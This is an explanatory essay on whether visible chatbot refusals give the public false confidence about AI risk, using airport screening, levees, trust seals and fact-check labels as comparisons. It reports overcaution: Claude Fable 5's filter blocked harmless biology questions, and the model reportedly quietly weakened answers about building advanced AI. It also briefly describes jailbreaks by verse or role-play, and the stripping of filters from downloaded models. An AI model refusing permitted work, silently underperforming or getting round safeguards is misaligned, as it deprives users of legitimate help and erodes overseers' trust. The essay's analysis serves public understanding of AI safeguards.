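# Do visible chatbot refusals give the public false confidence about AI risk?

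## What a refusal is and what people might conclude from it

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer requests written in ordinary language but refuse some of them. A refusal is a chatbot's visible statement that it will not do what the user asked. Chatbots refuse some requests that nearly everyone would want stopped, such as a request for help with a weapon, and some questions that any school textbook answers. Critics argue that these frequent, visible refusals persuade the public and policymakers that AI's dangerous abilities are under control when they are not. Assessing this argument requires evidence about what people conclude from refusals and separate evidence about what refusals prevent.

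A case from June 2026 involves both. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model open to ordinary subscribers, when a user asked it about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The user got a notice instead of an answer, which The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) reproduced. In the notice, Anthropic explained that its safety measures flag messages on most biology and cybersecurity topics and "may flag safe, normal content as well", and offered the user an older model. The company had a serious reason for caution, since its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon, meaning abilities that the person could not find anywhere else. Someone who saw only the notice might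 take it as proof of tight control, a sign of frightening power, or a joke.

### How a refusal comes about

Companies have two technical ways to make a chatbot decline a request: training the model to decline and putting filters around it. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains both for readers without a technical background.

Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text until it predicts the next word well. By then it holds information about a large part of human knowledge, including dangerous information. They then train it further on a much smaller set of example conversations, or on human or AI judgments of its answers. If these favor refusing to write, say, a fraudulent email, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. This later training mainly changes the model's tendency to answer. Much of the underlying knowledge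 remains, which is why rewording a request can sometimes bring it out.

Filters are separate programs, often small AI models, that check what the user sends or what the model is about to send back. Anthropic calls its filters classifiers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, these classifiers screened every prompt meant for Fable 5 and kept flagged prompts from reaching it. Instead, a weaker model answered or the user got an outright refusal. Fable 5 therefore probably never processed the question about mitochondria.

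A company can choose how strict to make such a filter. Anthropic places requests on a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with "dual-use" requests, which could serve good or bad ends, in between. It then draws a boundary and blocks everything on the harmful side. For the launch of Fable 5, it drew the boundary so far toward the benign end that the filter blocked almost all biology questions. It knew that many of them were harmless, but accepted those errors because missing a harmful request could be catastrophic and building a finer filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its own testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that by September some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer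 cybersecurity interventions per session.

People at the company write the rules behind the training and the filters. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. When OpenAI announced one updated version, it said that the section "Stay in bounds" was meant to cover every reason its models should refuse. The October 2025 version, since revised, listed among its goals both preventing serious harm and protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" (*Model Spec*, 2025). A chatbot may also decline because an answer would infringe a copyright or expose somebody's private details. Users often cannot tell which concern led to a refusal, and a refusal to provide song lyrics is not evidence either way about how the chatbot handles requests about weapons.

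Some researchers use "refusal" more broadly. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a paper on reducing mistaken refusals, tells human raters to also count an answer that looks helpful but leaves out the core of what the user wanted. That definition makes sense for measuring helpfulness but fits less well here, because an omission that nobody notices can neither reassure nor alarm anyone. At its launch, for example, Fable 5 openly redirected questions about biology but, as Fortune (2026) reported, also quietly weakened its answers to some requests about building advanced AI, a practice that Anthropic had disclosed in a 319-page technical document.

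### What refusals reveal about protection

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse, which is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Refusals are the safeguards users can see, while others are hidden from them. Misuse is most worrying when a model has a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could contribute to serious harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

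Safeguards can fail by refusing a harmless request, which is called over-refusal, or by letting a harmful one through. Users can deliberately cause the second kind of failure with a bypass, or jailbreak, which gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold. Rescorla notes that the methods can be surprisingly simple, such as putting the request into verse or asking the model to play a character who would comply. He judges that safeguards are modestly effective on models that a company runs on its own machines, and that stopping sophisticated users altogether is not practical. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and whoever runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters and retrain it until it no longer refuses.

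An ordinary user has almost no way to tell what share of harmful requests a safeguard stops, which is its catch rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its safeguards stop 60% of the harmful requests and also refuse 1% of the harmless ones. That makes 600 correct refusals and 9,990 over-refusals, while 400 harmful requests get through without producing any notice. If the catch rate rises to 99% and nothing else changes, the number of harmful requests that get through falls from 400 to 10. But total refusals rise only from 10,590 to 10,980, and a user who never asks for anything harmful sees no difference.

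Still, there is some reason to infer strong protection from frequent refusals. If a company keeps the same filter but sets it to block more readily, it will stop more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones. On that reasoning, the refused question about mitochondria was a sign of the wide safety margin that Anthropic intended. But companies also change the filter itself. Anthropic designed its August revision to block far fewer harmless questions while still generally catching the harmful and dual-use ones. To the extent that it succeeded, users saw many fewer refusals with little loss of protection.

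### Feeling safe and being safe

Critics who call refusals a show are borrowing from the study of physical security the idea of security theater, which means measures that make people feel safer while doing little or nothing to make them safer. The security specialist Bruce Schneier coined the term in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, where he wrote that some countermeasures "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" (quoted in Popik, *Security Theater*). People apply it most often to airport screening, but Schneier also applied it to the guards who check photo IDs in office lobbies, though nobody has explained what danger a photo ID rules out (reprinted in Mother Jones). In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) described the best defenses against terrorism as "largely invisible" and named investigation, intelligence and emergency response.

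False confidence is a broader idea than theater, and a more useful one for chatbots. It means trusting a protection more than it warrants. A safeguard that stops six in ten harmful requests is too effective to be called theater, but it still gives false confidence to anyone who believes it stops all of them. Critics therefore only have to show that people overrate refusals, not that refusals are useless.

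Whether people correct such a mistake depends on the evidence they see. Schneier (2008), in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, argued that feeling and reality converge when people have enough good and bad examples to judge by and emotion does not cloud their judgment. A town can check whether a new burglar alarm works by looking at its crime figures, but a country that had no terrorist attacks before or after building an antiterrorism system learns very little about whether the system works. Similarly, if no AI-assisted catastrophe has happened, the public cannot tell whether safeguards prevented one or nobody competent tried to cause one.

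Schneier later allowed, however, that security theater can do some good when people are more frightened than the facts justify, because it brings their feelings back into line with the facts. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an account of his talk on the subject, also records an objection from the audience that if the danger then grows, people will still feel safe and underestimate it. The objection is especially strong for AI, because abilities can change greatly from one model to the next while the refusal message stays familiar.

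### The claim in three links

The claim about false confidence is a chain of three propositions, and it needs all of them.

Refusals can give people false confidence only if people notice them and infer that the company controls the system, and it is not certain that they do. Many users rarely ask for anything a chatbot would refuse, and those who do meet a refusal may blame a glitch, prudishness or the company's fear of lawsuits. Yet even specialists are inclined to make the inference. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a paper on child safety experts, criticizes existing safety frameworks for treating refusal as a stand-in for safety. The cleanest test would be to randomly assign people to see either refusals or ordinary answers, then ask them how well they think the company controls the system.

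For their confidence to be false, people must also infer more control than exists. A finding that refusals make people feel safer would not be enough to show this. A researcher would need to measure both what people believe and how well the safeguard works against the same danger. Someone who concludes that a well-known chatbot will refuse a crude request for bomb-making instructions may well be right. They would be mistaken to expect the same protection against a patient attacker with a bypass, from downloaded models that have no filters, or from AI systems that take actions on a computer as well as answering questions.

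Finally, the belief must change what people do or which policies they support. A parent might supervise a child's chatbot use less closely. A voter might lose interest in mandatory testing, or a legislator might accept a demonstration of refusals in place of outside evidence. Schneier held that people base most security decisions on how secure they feel rather than how secure they are, which would make such effects likely. But that is an essayist's general claim about human nature, and people often hold mild opinions about technology that never affect what they do. Officials need separate study because companies brief them with material that most users never see.

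### Reassurance, alarm and dismissal

The critics' claim assumes that refusals reassure. Two rival responses are at least as easy to imagine.

A refusal may alarm people, who may reason that a system that has to refuse must be dangerous. In its notice, Anthropic somewhat encouraged this conclusion by telling users that the restrictions allowed it to release such a capable model sooner. People may also conclude that AI safety is prudishness or incompetence, and that those who warn about AI need not be taken seriously. Fable 5 drew this response too. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the excessive blocking had become a running joke, and also relayed the company's warning about biological weapons.

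A refusal can affect both how dangerous people think the model would be without safeguards and how well they think the safeguards work. Someone may conclude that the model is more powerful than they had supposed and also that the company has it firmly under control, so it is harder than it looks to tell reassurance from alarm. Asking people only whether they worry about AI would mix these beliefs together, so a good test would include separate questions about each.

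If people rated the safeguards as more effective and misuse as less likely after seeing refusals, that would be evidence that refusals reassure them. The evidence would be stronger if they also judged dangers unrelated to the refusals less likely, and stronger still if their support for outside checks fell. Comparing heavy chatbot users with everyone else is a much weaker test, because heavy users see more refusals but probably also liked the technology more to begin with.

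If people mainly reacted with alarm, seeing the same refusals would raise their estimates of the model's dangerous abilities. They would then think serious harm more likely and support restrictions more. The effect would depend partly on whether the refused request was itself frightening. Someone who sees a model refuse to explain nerve agents learns that the subject has come up, but a refusal to explain mitochondria may not alert them to anything frightening.

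If refusals led people to dismiss AI risk, they would think less of safety work in general, be less likely to believe the risks are real, and sympathize more with people who bypass safeguards. Complaints alone do not establish this. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. That is evidence of annoyance with a product, and a biologist can resent a blocked question while still taking biological weapons seriously.

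Some users suspect the company's motives rather than feeling reassured, alarmed or dismissive. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reported that users doing machine learning research accused Claude of deliberately working against them, while Anthropic attributed the behavior to too much caution. An experiment that gave participants only those three reactions to choose from would miss these users, along with the possibly much larger number of people who read a refusal, rephrase the question and think no more about it.

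## Visible protection in airports, flood plains and online shops

Researchers have had decades to study visible protection outside AI, such as airport checkpoints, river levees and the trust seals on shopping sites. Critics of refusals need evidence about whether people feel safer, whether they are safer, and whether they act differently. For each of these protections, researchers have measured at least one of the three.

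### Airport screening

The best-known evidence that visible security can fail badly comes from undercover tests of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports. Inspectors from its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), pose as passengers and try to carry fake bombs and banned weapons through checkpoints. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, ABC News, June 2015) reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests. In one test, an inspector set off a metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

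The figure is well attested but unofficial. ABC had it from officials who knew the results, and according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, government officials confirmed it to CNN. The government itself keeps the numbers secret. As the department's inspector general, John Roth, told a House committee in *TSA* (2015), he could say in public only that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and that they were consistent across all eight airports in the audit. (ABC had written of dozens of airports.)

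Roth said that ordinary auditors "without any special knowledge or training" carried out the 2015 tests and found "layers of security simply missing". The results therefore don't fit the defence that John Pistole, who ran the TSA in 2013, gave for earlier failures of this kind. He called those testers "super terrorists" because they knew the agency's procedures in detail. In the 2015 tests, screeners caught only 3 of 70 attempts. That small sample is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere between about 1% and 12%, but even 12% is very low.

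Later tests went somewhat better. Kerley and Cook's *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (2017) cites a source familiar with the next classified report, who said checkpoints had failed more than half the time. When the reporters suggested 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark", and added that this was an improvement. The public summary, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA’s Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), confirms only that inspectors found weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures. Screening that passengers never see has done poorly too. Roth's office found in 2014 that checked-bag screening had not improved in five years, despite more than $550 million of investment, and the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA’s Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) reported further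 weaknesses.

The most recent tests make it harder to call airport screening theater. For years American passengers took off their shoes at checkpoints, a rule that followed a failed attempt in 2001 to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb. In July 2025 the Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, let passengers keep their shoes on. Inspectors then found that some body scanners "can't scan shoes", according to press reports quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*. The inspector general sent Noem an urgent warning that August. CBS News, in *A security warning, buried*, described the new policy as politically popular and reported that the department let only 13 people see one key finding, none of them TSA leaders. Passengers cannot tell which parts of a checkpoint work by going through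 it, and they welcomed the end of a tiresome rule that had apparently been covering a real gap.

How much confidence people express in airport security depends heavily on who asks and how. In February 2002, when National Guard troops stood in airport concourses, Gallup found that eight in ten Americans thought airport security had improved a great deal or a fair amount since September 11, but people can think security has improved without thinking it is good. In July 2012, 41% of Americans called TSA screening extremely or very effective at preventing terrorism, Newport and Ander reported in *Americans' Views of TSA More Positive Than Negative*. Two years later, only half of the 2,234 adults in a Harris Poll said that it made flying safer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Only half of Americans say TSA screening makes flying safer* (2014). By contrast, 94% of travelers expressed confidence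 in TSA officers' ability to keep air travel safe in a survey covered by Government Executive's *TSA survey reveals 93% of travelers satisfied with passenger experience* (2023). The TSA ran that survey itself, among more than 13,000 people who had already chosen to fly.

The most useful poll is one by YouGov (2015), which questioned 1,000 adults two days after the ABC story broke. Only 12% called screening extremely or very effective. The news may not explain the drop from Gallup's 41%, because the two firms used different methods and a third of YouGov's respondents had not followed the story at all. Some 43% were at least somewhat confident that the TSA would catch a terrorist trying to board, which was too optimistic if the true catch rate was near 4%. About as many, 45%, had little or no confidence. Yet 58% called screening a necessary intrusion, and only 13% said that the screening on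 their last flight had not been tight enough. A sizable minority therefore overrated the checkpoints, while many others doubted them but still supported them.

Newport and Ander found no sign that frequent fliers believe in airport screening more than people who don't fly. Between 40% and 42% rated the procedures at least very effective, whether they had flown three times in the past year, once or never. Fliers did have a slightly better opinion of the agency's overall work, 57% against 52%. The two groups differ in income and much else, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that going through screening makes people believe in it.

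One sign that people treat inconvenience as protection comes from the Harris Poll. A majority worried that faster lines for travelers who had submitted background information might make flying less safe, although only half thought the ordinary lines made it safer. The inconvenience also discouraged people from flying, which the theory of false confidence would not predict. Economists at Cornell University estimated in 2007 that the screening of all checked bags, introduced at the end of 2002, cut passenger numbers by about 6%. They calculated that the extra driving led to about 129 more road deaths in a single quarter.

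The covert tests also do not settle whether checkpoints made passengers safer, because they measure how often a determined person gets through but not how many people the checkpoints deter. Despite his criticism, Roth told the committee that there was "no easy substitute for the checkpoint", since the intelligence agencies had not known of 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers. An attacker who overrates the checkpoint and expects arrest if he fails may stay at home, in which case his mistaken belief makes passengers somewhat safer.

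### Schneier's defense of theater

*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) argues that security theater can be worthwhile. It describes a maternity ward where every baby wore an electronic bracelet that would set off an alarm at the doors. Schneier counted about 233 abductions of infants from US hospitals and elsewhere in 22 years, against about 4 million births a year, or a chance of about 1 in 375,000. By comparison, 1 baby in 145 died in infancy from any cause. He concluded that hospitals used the bracelets mainly to calm mothers. He considered this a good reason to use them, because they were cheap and the mothers' fear far exceeded the danger. He thought the same of tamper-resistant seals on medicine bottles, which anyone with a syringe can defeat, and of the troops posted in airports after September 11, who had no bullets in their guns.

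The argument depends on knowing the real risk. Infant abductions had been counted for two decades, but no comparable data existed for terrorism in late 2001, so the claim that the troops brought feelings closer to the facts was much more of a guess. AI misuse resembles the terrorism case. Nobody can tell whether a refusal that calms a user corrects an exaggerated fear or creates false confidence without first estimating how likely serious misuse is, and the refusal doesn't help with that estimate.

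Schneier also noticed that hospitals have a legal motive for using the bracelets. A jury may care more about a weeping parent than about abduction statistics, so a bracelet protects the hospital in court. OpenAI's stated aim of avoiding legal and reputational harm gives a chatbot company a similar reason to refuse requests. Schneier did not recommend security theater in general, because he thought politicians and corporations usually use it to make people feel secure without doing the hard work of making them secure.

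### Building behind levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it, up to a certain height of water. In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the American geographer Gilbert White argued that flood defenses like this could increase losses by encouraging people to settle on land that would one day flood anyway. "Floods are 'acts of God,' but flood losses are largely acts of man," he wrote. A 1958 study of 17 American cities by White and his colleagues showed that building on flood plains had continued to spread despite heavy federal spending on flood control since 1936. Geographers now call this the levee effect.

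Suppose a river floods a town once in ten years on average and destroys $100 million of property each time, an expected loss of $10 million a year. A levee then cuts the frequency to once in a hundred years, and the expected loss falls to $1 million a year. If the town feels safe and grows until $1 billion of property stands behind the levee, the expected loss returns to $10 million a year, but it now comes from a single $1 billion flood in a place where few residents remember one. If the town grows any further, the levee will have raised the expected loss.

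Official rules can strengthen the effect. In the United States, borrowers generally do not have to insure a home against floods if it stands behind a levee that meets the federal "100-year" standard. Such a levee should hold against floods that have at least a 1% chance of happening in a given year. Over a 30-year mortgage, a yearly chance of 1% adds up to about 26%. One of the most direct measurements of false confidence in the levee literature comes from Ludy and Kondolf (2012), who surveyed a new subdivision behind levees in Stockton, California, and found that even well-educated residents did not understand their flood risk.

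Studies of what people did give similar results, with some complications. Ding and colleagues (2023) mapped urban growth across the United States and found that it sped up more on flood plains than in the surrounding counties after levees were built, though the effect had weakened in recent decades. Ferdous and colleagues (2020) compared areas with different levels of flood protection along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. More people lived in the better-protected areas, and death rates there were higher in the 2017 floods.

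The dispute is over what causes this. Governments build levees where they expect growth, so some of the building would have happened without them. Sometimes growth is the purpose. When the Army Corps of Engineers justified the levees around New Orleans in the 1960s, it expected nearly four-fifths of the benefits to come from new development on the protected land (Burby, 2006). People may also knowingly build in a dangerous place because the land is valuable or because they expect the government to pay for much of the damage. New houses behind a levee are therefore weak evidence of false confidence. The Stockton survey is better evidence because it recorded what people believed.

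Economists and psychologists have looked for the same pattern in individual behavior. They call it risk compensation, which means taking more risks when protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had saved no lives overall, because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. Cohen and Einav (2003) later studied seat belt laws state by state and found that the laws did save lives, with no significant rise in deaths among people outside the cars.

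The research on helmets is similarly mixed. Gamble and Walker (2016) had 80 people play a gambling game while wearing either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, supposedly to hold an eye tracker, and the helmet wearers took more risks. But Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of helmets and risky behavior and found that 18 did not support risk compensation, three were mixed, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory. Protection does not reliably lead people to take more risks, so a finding that refusals reassure users would not show that those users behave less carefully.

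### Trust seals on websites

In the early 2000s many websites displayed a badge from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, asked whether sites with the badge deserved more trust than sites without it. He compared about half a million of the most popular sites, and also looked at a stricter privacy seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau. His data came from SiteAdvisor, and he disclosed that he sat on the firm's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites automatically, gave each web form a different email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also tested the programs it found for spyware by installing them on isolated virtual computers.

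| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. One certified site belonged to Direct Revenue, whose advertising software sometimes installed itself without permission and disguised itself as a printer driver. Another, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and an email address given to it received 485 messages a week.

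Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, which occurs when an offer disproportionately attracts the people it ought to keep out. For example, bad drivers want more car insurance than good ones. A famous and honest shop gains little from a trust seal because customers already trust it. A site that lives by spam has much more to gain, and if the certifier barely checks, the seal costs it no more than it costs the honest shop. A cheap sign of safety therefore appeals most to sites that customers would otherwise distrust.

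He reasoned that a seal should raise a shopper's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. In his data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A shopper who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal. The difference was small in absolute terms, though, and nearly 95% of the sites with the seal passed SiteAdvisor's tests.

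TRUSTe's checks seem to have been loose. According to Edelman, it relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require any change from a member. Its membership also got worse. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on TRUSTe's list in January 2006. That figure is lower than the one in the table because the list included sites beyond the popular ones counted there. Edelman suggested that the good early members had given the seal a reputation, which worse sites could exploit until users noticed.

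TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every site had to change something before it did. Both statements may be true, but a certifier can turn away 12% of applicants and still end up with a worse group than average if enough bad sites apply. A stronger objection is that Edelman measured things TRUSTe never promised. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and did not limit how much email a site sent or what its software did. But that is also a problem for shoppers if they took a badge about privacy policies for a general guarantee of good conduct.

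The evidence has two other weaknesses. Complex sites can fail an automated test in more ways, and they may also be more likely to buy a seal. When Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the gap shrank but remained statistically significant. The apparent success of the stricter BBBOnLine seal rests on finding three bad sites when the average rate would have produced about seven, a difference that chance could explain.

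The evidence on whether the seals made anyone feel safer is indirect. Edelman pointed out that a site can test the badge by showing it to a random share of visitors and comparing sign-ups, and that hundreds of firms renewed their certification year after year. He also cited research finding that sellers with seals on price comparison sites could charge more without losing customers. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, endorsed private certification as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation. Critics of refusals fear a similar effect on policy, although by Edelman's measure TRUSTe's members were not yet worse than other sites at that time.

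### Which parts apply to chatbots

The airport comparison holds only if people judge a protection by what they can see of it and hear no news of its failures. Chatbot users are mostly in that position, and the Harris Poll suggests that some of them will read inconvenience as safety. But every airport passenger goes through a checkpoint, whereas many chatbot users seldom meet a refusal. Deterrence also differs, because a failed attempt at an airport can end in prison, while a failed request to a chatbot usually wastes a few seconds and at worst loses the user an account. Attackers who can test a safeguard this easily will not overestimate it for long. If a safeguard stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting through at least once.

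The levee comparison holds only if refusals protect against common dangers and somebody relies on that protection in a way that makes a rare failure worse. Ordinary users hardly fit this description, because they risk very little by trusting a chatbot's refusals, whereas a homeowner who trusts a levee risks a house. The victims of a serious misuse might never have used a chatbot. Companies fit the description better. Anthropic told users that the restrictions on Fable 5 had let it release such a capable model sooner, much as the Army Corps counted on levees to open up land. Such a decision can be reasonable if the company has measured its safeguards well, but it has less evidence to rely on than the Corps did. Engineers have long records of river levels, and they don't face an opponent searching for weak points, as a company does when people try to misuse its model.

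The comparison with trust seals holds only if a careless developer can produce refusals as easily as a careful one, which is partly true. Training a model to decline an obvious request for a bomb recipe takes much less work than making it withstand a patient attacker, and the two models look alike to anyone who asks only the obvious question. But refusals drive customers away, whereas seals attract them, so a developer who cares only about sales has good reason to keep refusals to a minimum. That should make frequent refusals a more reliable sign of care than TRUSTe's badge was. Edelman's test could settle the matter if catch rates for a large number of chatbots were available to compare with how often each one refuses.

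## Fact-check warnings and belief in what goes unlabeled

Putting warnings on some items can mislead people about the items without them. In December 2016, Facebook began putting "Disputed" tags on news stories that fact-checkers had debunked. Fact-checkers can't keep up with everything people post, so a reader might wrongly suppose that any story without a tag had passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested for this mistake in *The Implied Truth Effect*, whose title refers to the rise in belief in unlabeled items when other items carry a warning. Similarly, people who see a chatbot refuse some requests might conclude that the ones it answers are safe.

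### What a missing warning is worth

Pennycook and colleagues start with a model of a perfectly rational reader who uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The reader has an initial belief about whether a headline is true, and estimates how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it and how often they make mistakes. In the model, a warning always lowers belief in a headline, and the absence of a warning always raises it.

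A simplified case shows why. Suppose that half of all headlines are true, and that fact-checkers examine half of all headlines and tag every false one they examine, but no true ones. Out of 100 headlines, the 50 true ones and 25 of the false ones have no tag. An untagged headline therefore has a 67% chance of being true (50 out of 75), compared with 50% for headlines overall. If fact-checkers examine only a tenth of all headlines, the chance is 53%.

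So it is reasonable to trust untagged headlines a little more, because they are more often true. Readers will also give that extra trust to the 25 false headlines that were not tagged, but this is a flaw in the system, not an error by the reader. Readers become falsely confident when they overestimate how many headlines fact-checkers examine. Someone who thinks fact-checkers examine half of all headlines, when they examine a tenth, will estimate that 67% of untagged headlines are true when the estimate should be 53%.

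The model also implies a remedy. If fact-checkers mark true headlines "TRUE" as well, an unlabeled headline must be one that nobody has checked. The missing label then gives no information about whether the headline is true, and the implied truth effect should fall to zero.

### The same arithmetic for refusals

To apply the model to chatbots, put answered requests in the place of untagged headlines and harmless requests in the place of true ones. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmless, *c* is the catch rate, and the chatbot never refuses a harmless request, the probability that an answered request is harmless is

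*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *c*)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of requests are harmless and users believe the catch rate is 45%. They would then put the probability that an answered request is harmless at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.55) = 0.88. If the true catch rate is 9%, the correct probability is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.91) = 0.81. The false confidence is the difference, about 6.4 percentage points before rounding. With no safeguard the probability would be 0.80, so only about 1.5 of the users' 8 points of extra trust are justified. By the same formula, users who underestimate the catch rate, perhaps because they don't take refusals seriously, would have too little confidence.

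Harmful requests are probably much rarer than one in five. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, both probabilities exceed 99.9% and the gap almost disappears. But users are still just as wrong about the harmful requests, expecting 550 of every 1,000 to get an answer when 910 do. For a danger like biological weapons, where a single success could be a catastrophe, that mistake matters far more than the one about typical answers, and a survey about only the safety of typical answers would miss it.

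If the chatbot in the example refused 9% of both harmless and harmful requests, an answered request would be no more likely to be harmless than any other. A user who sees a chatbot refuse many harmless requests therefore has less reason to trust what it does answer, unless those refusals come from a strict setting that also refuses more harmful requests.

### Two experiments with headlines

Real readers may not reason like this. To find out, Pennycook and colleagues recruited 5,271 Americans in the summer of 2017 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines, formatted as Facebook posts. A control group saw no warnings, while everyone else saw six of the false headlines tagged "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".

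On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of tagged false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for untagged false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines, which were never tagged. The rise for untagged headlines was statistically clear, but only about a third as large as the drop for tagged ones.

Under the model, the effect could also have been much larger. Two-thirds of the untagged headlines in the warning group were true, compared with half of the full set, so a reader who knew how the experiment worked could have raised their trust considerably. Participants did not know this, and their ratings were not probabilities. Still, a rise of about one hundredth of the scale suggests that most of them inferred little or nothing from a missing tag. Many may never have noticed the tags. When the researchers asked some participants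 what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had checked and verified the headline.

In the second experiment, the warnings were harder to overlook because "FALSE" was stamped in red across the picture. All 1,568 participants had said they would sometimes share political content on social media. The researchers told them the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, then asked which ones they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels, a second saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones.

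| Labels shown | Would share false headline labeled "FALSE" | Would share unlabeled false headline | Would share unlabeled true headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| "FALSE" only | 16.1% | 36.2% | 44.5% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" | 13.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% |

Willingness to share an unlabeled false headline rose by 6.4 points when other headlines carried warnings. Adding "TRUE" labels slightly reversed this effect, but also made people less willing to share unlabeled true headlines. Beliefs changed in the same direction. Of the people who saw only "FALSE" labels, 38.3% thought that fact-checkers had verified the unlabeled headlines, compared with 16.0% of those who saw both kinds. The instructions had plainly told the "FALSE"-only group that some unlabeled headlines were unchecked, so explaining a labeling system does not stop everyone from misinterpreting it.

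Pennycook and colleagues calculate that if fact-checkers tag fewer than a third of false headlines, the warnings could increase the total spread of false news. In their second experiment, sharing fell by 13.7 percentage points for labeled false headlines and rose by 6.4 for unlabeled ones, so the two effects balance when about 32% of false headlines have labels. But participants had been told that Snopes checked 75% of the headlines. The model predicts a smaller implied truth effect on a site where everyone knows that fact-checkers examine very little, as the researchers acknowledge, so the break-even point there would be lower.

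### Has anyone found the effect again?

Researchers largely agree that warnings work on the items that carry them. Martel and Rand reviewed the research in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2024) and concluded that labels reduce both belief in marked items and their spread. Their *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. But those experiments put warnings on a high proportion of the false posts, so they provide little evidence about a site that labels only a few.

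The evidence on unlabeled items is weaker. Clayton, Blair and colleagues ran a similar experiment in May 2017 with 2,994 people, before they knew of the Pennycook team's work (*Real Solutions for Fake News?*, 2021). Each participant who saw headlines rated three true and six false ones, and in the groups with tags, four of the six false headlines carried either "Disputed" or "Rated false". On tagged headlines, "Disputed" cut the share of people who thought a false headline at least somewhat accurate from 29% to 19%, and "Rated false" cut it to 16%.

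Clayton and colleagues found no significant change in belief in the untagged false headlines. They estimated increases of 0.02 and 0.04 on a four-point scale, close to the 0.03 that Pennycook's team had reported. They noted that their experiment was not precise enough to detect an effect that small, so the lack of a significant change is not evidence against one.

They did find a different side effect. Some participants first saw a general warning about misleading articles, modeled on one Facebook had shown its users. It lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points, but also lowered belief in true ones by 0.12. Visible warnings can therefore make people more suspicious as well as more trusting, which is closer to the view that refusals alarm people.

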